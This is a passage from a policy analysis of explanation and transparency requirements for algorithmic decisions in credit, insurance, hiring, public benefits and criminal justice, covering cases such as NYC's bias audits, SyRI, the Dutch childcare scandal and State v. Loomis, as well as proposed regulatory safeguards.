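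This is close to the scorecard that Rudin recommends, used across a national credit market. It also weakens SCHUFA's old argument that its factors and their weights had to stay secret. A person with a wrongly recorded default can now see how many points it took off her score and check whether correcting it would probably change a lender's decision.

The new score will also be a test of the fear that applicants game published rules. Applicants cannot make their oldest credit card older, and those who avoid payment defaults really are safer borrowers. But they can put off credit enquiries for a few months without becoming any more likely to repay. If the criteria that are easy to influence start to predict defaults less well, gaming is a likely cause. To measure how much accuracy the simpler score loses, independent researchers would need to run the old and new scores on the same borrowers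 and compare how well each separates those who later default from those who repay.

A readable score can still be unfair. Points for time at the current address favour people who seldom move over students and people who move for work. Clear presentation only makes this easier to see and dispute. It also does not explain the lender's whole decision, because a bank usually combines SCHUFA's score with income and its own records, perhaps in a complex model. The customer could then understand her 640 points without knowing why the bank refused her.

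### Insurance

Explanations in insurance usually concern a price rather than a refusal, and many insurers calculate that price with a readable formula. Suppose car insurance starts at €400 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 1.3 for a young driver, 1.1 for the type of car and 0.9 for a quiet district:

€400 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 0.9 = €514.80

Without the factor for age, the driver would pay €396, so her age costs her €118.80. She can check each factor, but its effect in euros depends on the other factors, so the same age factor would cost her more in a more expensive district. A machine learning model might predict claims better by finding combinations, such as young drivers in particular cars on particular roads, but the insurer could no longer give her a short list of multipliers.

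Rights to an explanation are less consistent in insurance than in credit. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not cover insurance. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires US insurers to notify people they charge more because of a credit report, but the notice concerns the report and any credit score, not the rest of the pricing model. The EU AI Act classifies insurance systems as high-risk only if they assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A driver who is refused car insurance therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, although the GDPR may give her one if the decision was fully automated.

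Supervisors have tried to fill some of this gap by interpreting existing rules. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on supervising AI, which describes how its existing principles apply and adds no new requirements. In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most of those used in car and home insurance. EIOPA bases its expectations on insurance laws that already require sound governance and fair treatment of customers, and it holds insurers responsible for systems they buy as well as those they build.

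Both documents let an insurer decide how to handle a hard-to-explain model based on what is at stake. The insurer can use a simpler model, such as the car insurance formula, or keep the complex one and apply tools such as LIME or SHAP, provided it understands their limits. Where these tools don't explain enough, it can compensate with other safeguards, such as human oversight, closer monitoring or limits on what the system may do.

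This flexibility makes sense for an industry that uses AI both to sort emails and to set prices. A customer loses little if nobody can explain why software sent her email to the wrong department. But the option of compensating safeguards is the easiest to abuse, because an insurer could keep an opaque pricing model and appoint someone to oversee it. The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers showed that professionals can follow a discriminatory model even when warned about it.

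A limit on the system is easier to check than a promise to oversee it. The insurer could calculate the price with its readable formula and let the complex model adjust it by at most 5% either way. The driver would pay between €489.06 and €540.54. The insurer could explain most of her price exactly, and a supervisor could confirm from the records that the model never exceeded its limit. The insurer would lose some accuracy. The small adjustments could also still add up to a disadvantage for one group, so the supervisor would have to compare them across groups as well.

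## Requirements in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice

Many job applicants, welfare claimants and criminal defendants learn less about a decision than a US lender must tell a borrower in a refusal letter, yet they depend heavily on being able to challenge it. A borrower can try another bank, but a claimant has only one benefits office, a defendant cannot choose another court, and a job applicant may face the same software at another employer. US hiring laws rely mainly on notices and published statistics. Public bodies have long had to give reasons for their decisions, but usually not for choosing whom to investigate. In criminal courts, judges have used risk scores whose calculation the defendant could not see.

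### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. According to the department's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page meets this notice requirement.

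The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a discrimination claim.

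If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a serious disparity. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women are one ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

### How many employers complied

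In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

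Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Since each audit contains many ratios, one low ratio is weak evidence about a tool. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them.

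Of the audits, 83% also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Adding 20 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example shows how much this matters. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and their ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

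Some auditors used invented test data, which the law permits when real data are scarce. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit's results had no evident connection to how the software treats people.

New York State's comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

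According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires. The reply is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints, and does not receive most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why so few people complain.

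The agency's approach may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior Federal Trade Commission official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency's larger budget, new data analysis division and focus on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

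Even with better enforcement, an applicant would not learn why she was rejected. If the software misread the dates on her CV and recorded a five-year career gap, the audit would not reveal the error, even if its ratios were perfect. Nor would the notice, which might say only that the tool assesses experience. The published figures may come mostly from other employers, because auditors can pool data from companies that use the same tool. She also has no general right to have a person assess her instead. DLA Piper writes of a right to "opt out", but the city's guide requires employers only to give instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for instance because of a disability.

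### Colorado's AI law after two years of changes

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024 but has never applied it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

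The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. It mainly requires companies to inform people, whereas the 2024 law it replaced would have required them to take steps against algorithmic discrimination.

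An employer must give notice that it uses an automated tool, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision to reject an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data involved. She can also have incorrect data corrected, though she cannot demand that a score or prediction be corrected. She can ask for a human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

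The employer does not have to tell the applicant why it rejected her. The 2024 law would have required the principal reasons, but the new text omits that duty. The person who conducts the human review must have access to the principal factors behind the tool's output, so the employer will often have the information the applicant needs. In the example of the misread CV, she might learn that the tool used her employment history but not that it had found a five-year gap. The attorney general must adopt rules on how to describe a tool's role, which could reduce this problem.

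Those rules are also due by 1 January 2027. The attorney general issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a grace period of at least a year. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

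Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice but can still sue for discrimination.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that they cover fewer tools and businesses but give people more information. A hiring tool falls outside California's rules if the recruiter understands its score, considers other relevant information and has authority to decide differently. Colorado's rules still cover the tool if the score carried more than trivial weight and affected the outcome.

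### Drivers dismissed by an app

Colorado's employment provisions apply only to work that creates or may create an employer–employee relationship. They may not protect drivers whom the law treats as self-employed, even when an app controls much of their work by assigning rides, setting pay and closing accounts.

British drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam, where both had subsidiaries that handled drivers' data. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud without telling them what they were supposed to have done. In 2021 a district court accepted that Uber employees had been sufficiently involved in those dismissals, which put them outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and ruled that the drivers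 were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

The appeal court also ordered the companies to disclose how they allocated rides, set prices and calculated fraud probability scores, and it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse altogether. The drivers did not get their explanations immediately, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay about €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

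The drivers had to argue about how much Uber's staff had done because the GDPR right depends on it. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes most of that argument unnecessary, since its rules on algorithms apply to decisions that an automated system either takes or supports. The rules cover both employees and the self-employed. A platform must disclose the main parameters of its system and their relative importance. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply.

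EU countries had to write these rights into national law by 2 December 2026. A driver in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though the GDPR still applies.

| Rule | What workers or applicants learn beforehand | What they can learn about their own result | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | That the employer uses a tool, and what it assesses | Nothing | No general right |
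| Colorado, from January 2027 | That the employer uses a tool | The tool's role, and the types and sources of data | If commercially reasonable |
| California, from January 2027 | How the tool works and how to opt out | How it processed their data, and the output | An opt-out or an appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |
| EU Platform Work Directive | The main parameters and their importance | Written reasons for serious decisions | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |

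For ordinary hiring in the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually give rejected candidates a right to an explanation.

### What a benefits office has to explain

Public authorities had to give people reasons for decisions long before they used computers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments. Dutch administrative law requires authorities to base every decision on sound reasons and to state them. England has no such general rule, but legislation requires reasons for many benefit decisions.

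Transparency and explanation requirements can have a strong effect when a formula sets a person's benefits. Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal the formula it used, calling it a trade secret. A court made the state disclose the formula, and experts then found serious flaws in the data behind it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the claimants' right to due process.

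The duty to explain is weaker when a system only decides whom officials should investigate. Being selected is usually not a formal decision, so officials don't have to give the person reasons. If the investigation finds nothing, the person may not learn that it began with a risk score.

### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system of this kind called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication. Legislation from 2014 let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data on people, including work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits. The system compared the data with a secret risk model and produced reports on people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not automatically notify the people named in the reports, who could find out only if they knew about the system and asked.

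Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not determine whether the intrusion was proportionate. The state would not disclose the risk model, the indicators or the thresholds because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court also could not verify whether SyRI used simple decision rules or a self-learning model, which the two sides disputed.

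The secrecy also prevented the court from ruling out discrimination. If officials search only poor districts, they will find fraud only there, and the results can appear to justify the choice of districts. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s. It reclaimed childcare benefits in full over minor errors, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

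From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes how an official then reviewed each high-risk application without being told why the model had flagged it. This review was meant as a safeguard, but the official could not tell when nationality had raised the score.

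Parents knew even less, and many never learned which document was missing or what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Courts heard the appeals one at a time and looked mainly at whether each family could prove its childcare costs. No single file showed that the tax authority had picked out people without Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority established this by examining how the tax authority processed data across all applicants, and in December 2021 fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing.

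The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials and courts also read the law as requiring full repayment, and the highest administrative court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. A letter accurately explaining the risk score would have left a family with the same bill, but it might have let parents and journalists notice the role of nationality years earlier.

In a 2017 case on permits for nitrogen pollution, the same court had already ruled that an authority relying on software must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it without waiting for a request. Otherwise, neither citizens nor judges can check the decision.

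### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal government bases its explanation requirements on the harm a system could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, for each planned system and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels. The table gives the main requirements as the government first issued them.

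| Level | Likely effect on people | Explanation | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | A general account of common results, for example on a web page | The system alone |
| II | Moderate and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal | The system alone |
| III | High and hard to reverse | With every refusal | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | With every refusal | A human makes the final decision |

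The government later specified that an explanation should cover the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision, and tell people how to challenge it. This is more than Colorado requires of employers. The design also focuses effort on decisions where mistakes do the most damage, rather than on routine reminders, for which few people need a personal letter.

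Its weak point is that departments assess their own systems. A department that rates a benefits system at level II rather than level III avoids having to use a human decision-maker and send most of the letters. Departments publish their answers, so outsiders can at least dispute them. By 2025, however, departments had published only a few dozen assessments, while a new federal register listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about individuals and fall outside the directive, so the gap does not measure non-compliance.

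Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, public bodies disclose information about their tools to the public rather than to the person affected. They fill in a template describing a tool's purpose, data, influence on decisions, risks and human oversight. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact directly with the public.

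Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were public in January 2025, more than three years after the standard appeared, though more have been published since. In autumn 2023, the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey already had 74 AI uses running. Some of those uses did not need a record, but nobody outside government could tell which.

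A British benefits claimant could learn from a record that a department uses a model to look for fraud, but not whether the model had flagged her. A Canadian whose application fails is more likely to get an explanation, but it may not show how the system treats everyone else. The same limit arose with BOSCO in Spain. The Dutch families would have needed information about both their own cases and the system as a whole.

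### Eric Loomis and the secret score

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a shooting, but he denied taking part in it. The court received a report with COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

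Loomis could see his COMPAS scores and many of the answers behind them, but not how the tool weighted those answers, which its maker, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret. He argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, and that using a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). In its view, he could verify the information in the report, since it came from public records and his own answers. It did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. Instead, it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to state independent grounds for the sentence. Every report containing the scores must also carry written warnings that:

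- trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the company weights the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- no study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the company did not develop it for sentencing.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on the case doubted that these warnings would make judges sceptical, because they do not indicate how far to discount a score. A judge who learns that a tool may overrate Black defendants still does not know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory model despite a warning, which supports that doubt.

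The court's reasoning about accuracy is also incomplete. Loomis could confirm that the report listed his previous arrests correctly, but he could not have detected a mistake in the weights or the addition. If a score may not affect the prison term, it is hard to see why the sentencing judge needs a report that classifies the defendant as dangerous. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* remains the law in Wisconsin.

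### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas treated a similar secret differently a year later. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS kept the calculations secret, and the district did not verify them.

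In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even their expert, who had limited access to the software, could not reproduce them. The scores depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change others, and the district would not rerun the whole analysis for a single complaint. Many teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs, and the judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial.

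The judge did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that if the district wanted to dismiss people based on secret scores, the remedy was to stop that policy and let SAS keep its method secret. The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to end a teacher's contract based on such scores if the teacher could not verify them.

The two rulings do not formally conflict. The Texas judge decided only that the claim deserved a trial, and the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Still, it is odd that the teachers got better protection for their jobs than Loomis did for his liberty. The Texas approach also shows that a court can protect a company's secret without accepting an unverifiable score, by telling the public body to decide by other means.

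### Newer rules on risk scores

Idaho has departed furthest from the reasoning in *Loomis*. Since 2019, state law has required public access to the records used to build and validate pretrial risk tools. Defendants can inspect the calculations behind their own scores, and nobody may invoke trade secrecy in court to prevent this.

Congress took a similar approach to federal prisons in the First Step Act of 2018, which ordered the Justice Department to publish its risk assessment system. The resulting tool, PATTERN, assigns points for factors such as age and disciplinary record, and a prisoner can add up his own score. Official reviews have found that PATTERN overpredicts some kinds of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, which a prisoner could not discover from his own score.

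In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the prison service's use of psychological and risk assessments that it had not shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information. The court based its decision on the lack of testing, so Ewert did not need to know how the tools had arrived at his results.

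Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts about criminal activity remain legal. From December 2027, the Act will treat those that police use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk and require their providers to document and test them. However, it places law enforcement systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so defence lawyers will not be able to use the database to find out which tools their local police use.

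## How a regulator can set the requirement for a given use

A rejected job applicant learns nothing about her own case from New York's bias audits, and a US borrower learns nothing from her refusal letter about how the lender treats everyone else. A regulator can avoid such mismatches by working out what people need to do with the information before deciding what organisations must disclose. The choices are:

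1. Who must be able to do what with the information?
2. May the organisation use a complex model?
3. Who checks the explanations, and how?
4. What happens when an explanation falls short?

### Tiers of risk and complexity

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose ways to set the requirement in finance, though their proposals are not official policy of the Bank for International Settlements. They reviewed model risk management guidelines from five countries and found that few mention explainability, although many of the requirements depend on it. For instance, a board cannot challenge a model if nobody can explain to the board how the model behaves.

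Under one proposal, the required level of explainability would depend on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. The highest standards would apply where a bank has to explain decisions to outsiders, such as customers or supervisors, or where a wrong output could do serious damage. A loan model meets both conditions. For these uses, the bank would normally choose an interpretable model or explain a complex one with several methods.

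Many banks already rate their models by risk, and under some guidelines a lack of explainability raises the risk rating. An opaque model is therefore subject to stricter requirements for explanations that the bank cannot provide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, though it also gives banks a sensible reason to prefer simpler models. However, a bank whose complex model is much better has no way to comply.

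The proposed solution has two steps. Developers would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler "challenger" models in scenarios with substantially different inputs, for example loans from a recession as well as from good years. If the complex model still fell short of the explainability standard, the bank could get an exception only if the model were "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the gap in explainability were limited in view of the risk, and the bank added safeguards.

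### Who decides that a model is clearly better

The proposal does not specify who makes this judgement or how large the gain must be. A bank that runs its own comparison can choose a weak model to compare against, such as a basic logistic regression. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the comparison to include a well-built additive model, setting in advance how the gain is measured and how large it must be, and having someone independent repeat the test on newer loans.

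Suppose a complex model and a scorecard make predictions for 10,000 past borrowers and disagree about 600 of them. The complex model is right about 330 of the 600 and the scorecard about the other 270, so the complex model is right about 60 more borrowers, a gain in accuracy of 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true gain is probably between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The regulator can be fairly certain that the complex model is better, but still has to decide whether such a small gain justifies an exception.

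A small lender with 1,000 past borrowers and the same rates would get counts of 33 and 27. The true difference could be from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.1, so the lender could not qualify even if its model were just as good. Both tests also leave out the people the lenders refused.

### What the safeguards can replace

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several safeguards for a model that gets an exception. The bank, and sometimes an outside party, would frequently test whether outputs stay consistent when conditions vary. The bank would also monitor outputs continuously, manage its data more strictly and have people oversee the model. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations. For uses with a large potential impact, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

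A bank that usually refuses 20–24% of applicants each week could set a circuit breaker to stop the system when refusals reach 30%. If a faulty data feed made every applicant appear to have no payment history, the system would stop before the bank sent out thousands of wrong refusals. The bank should keep its old scorecard in working order so that it can switch to it when the system stops. A circuit breaker will not catch a mistake that affects one person.

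Human oversight is the least reliable substitute, and it failed to prevent discrimination in the European Commission's experiment. An officer who sees a score she cannot interpret has little basis for overruling it, unless she has relevant information that the model was not given. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than human oversight. A regulator could accept oversight as a substitute only where a test with planted errors shows that the bank's officers catch enough of them.

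None of these safeguards gives a refused applicant a reason for the refusal. A stability test may show that the model would refuse her again tomorrow, but it does not help her find an error in her file. An exception can therefore relax what the bank's validators must understand about the model, but it should not reduce the explanation the applicant receives. In the EU, where the GDPR right applies, an exception could not reduce that explanation anyway, because the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

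### Capital floors

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A supervisor can limit the damage from a bad model by setting a minimum for the result. Under Basel III, the international standard for banks, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other holdings, adjusted for risk) must be counted as at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

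Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion. The bank must count at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion, so a basic capital requirement of 8% comes to €5.8 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a higher floor for complex models, or limiting their use to certain risks and exposures. With a floor of 85% (an invented figure), the bank would need €6.8 billion in capital.

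The floor works even if nobody can explain the model, but it reduces the bank's reward for building a better one. It also applies only to the total, so the model could still underestimate the risk of particular loans.

### Explanation cards

For the explanations themselves, a regulator could require the cards that Günther and colleagues propose. Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The bank refuses an applicant who has no savings and advises her to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card then adds that:

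- the advice remains valid for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she does not open a checking account;
- her housing and any other loans make no difference;
- a change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her could undo the result;
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

To write the second half of the card, the bank has to find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input such that

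f(x) ≥ t for every application x between l and u

Here f(x) is the model's score, t is the pass mark, and the suggested application lies inside the limits. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative in their strict sense. The proof holds even for a tiny region, which would be useless to a borrower, so the card has to state the region's size. A regulator could set a minimum size, for instance by requiring that the advice still hold when the borrower is a year older and their income has changed by 10%.

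The condition about the checking account is strange because a borrower who opens one to receive her wages could lose the loan, and the card gives no justification for this. But the card does show the rule, which an ordinary counterfactual letter would have hidden, so a supervisor can ask the bank why its model has it.

The bank can read these limits directly from a single decision tree. With hundreds of trees, it would need much more computation or have to test a sample of applications, which might miss exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Regulators should want those studies before making cards compulsory, because in the British credit experiment, extra detail raised people's confidence but worsened their judgement.

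A second card, for doctors, accompanies SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. One patient is 43, and his age has a SHAP value of −0.22. A doctor who sees that age has higher SHAP values for older patients cannot be sure that the model would rate him as riskier if he were older. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction fell with age because age also changed the SHAP values of other inputs. The card therefore shows the range of changes in the prediction when age is varied for the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor should not infer the effect of age from the SHAP values.

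### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A regulator could also recommend particular explanation methods. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten of them against the AI Act's duties on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness covers stability and resistance to manipulation. The complexity criterion calls for brevity in explanations to an affected person but detail in technical documentation. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The researchers excluded methods that explain the wrong thing, such as a single output when the Act requires documentation of the whole system.

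| AI Act duty | What needs explaining | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation to the affected person | One decision, afterwards | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, instructions and oversight | Single outputs and the whole system | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11, technical documentation | The whole system, beforehand | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

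Anchors produces short if-then rules for individual predictions, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, an average of 0.80.

Averaging lets a method's high ratings offset a serious fault. Anchors comes second for Article 86 because its rules are so short, even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability. An applicant might get different reasons if the bank ran it twice. The criteria also omit whether the person can act on the explanation. SHAP comes first for Article 86, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can't generally show an applicant which change would help her.

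Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. They did not similarly vary their own ratings, which matter more. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings for Article 86 fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance, and they have not yet tried the scheme on real systems, so it is better suited to shortlisting methods than to approving them.

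### European standards and guidelines

Companies will rely heavily on technical standards to comply with the AI Act. If a system meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply. A weak standard on explanations would therefore be hard for a regulator to correct later.

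The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the main standards, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work but does not specify what an explanation must contain.

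The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, matters more for explanations. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still under development, along with the standards on risk management, logging and human oversight. The standards bodies sent out the risk management draft for comment in May 2026 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and German consultation on the oversight draft ended on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

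iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the logging standard. The duties for Annex III systems begin only about six months later, so providers have to design their systems while the standards may still change. Under the draft, logs must let an authority verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such logs would not show why a model refused a particular borrower. Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify and trace the harm, which could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

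On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop the EU's AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's guidelines on transparency and on high-risk systems do not specify how good an explanation has to be, for example when a bank refuses a loan. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission published the transparency guidelines on 20 July. They cover disclosure that AI is in use. The draft dealt with matters such as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems,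 from May 2026, concern which systems the strict duties cover.

### A loan refusal and a hospital triage tool

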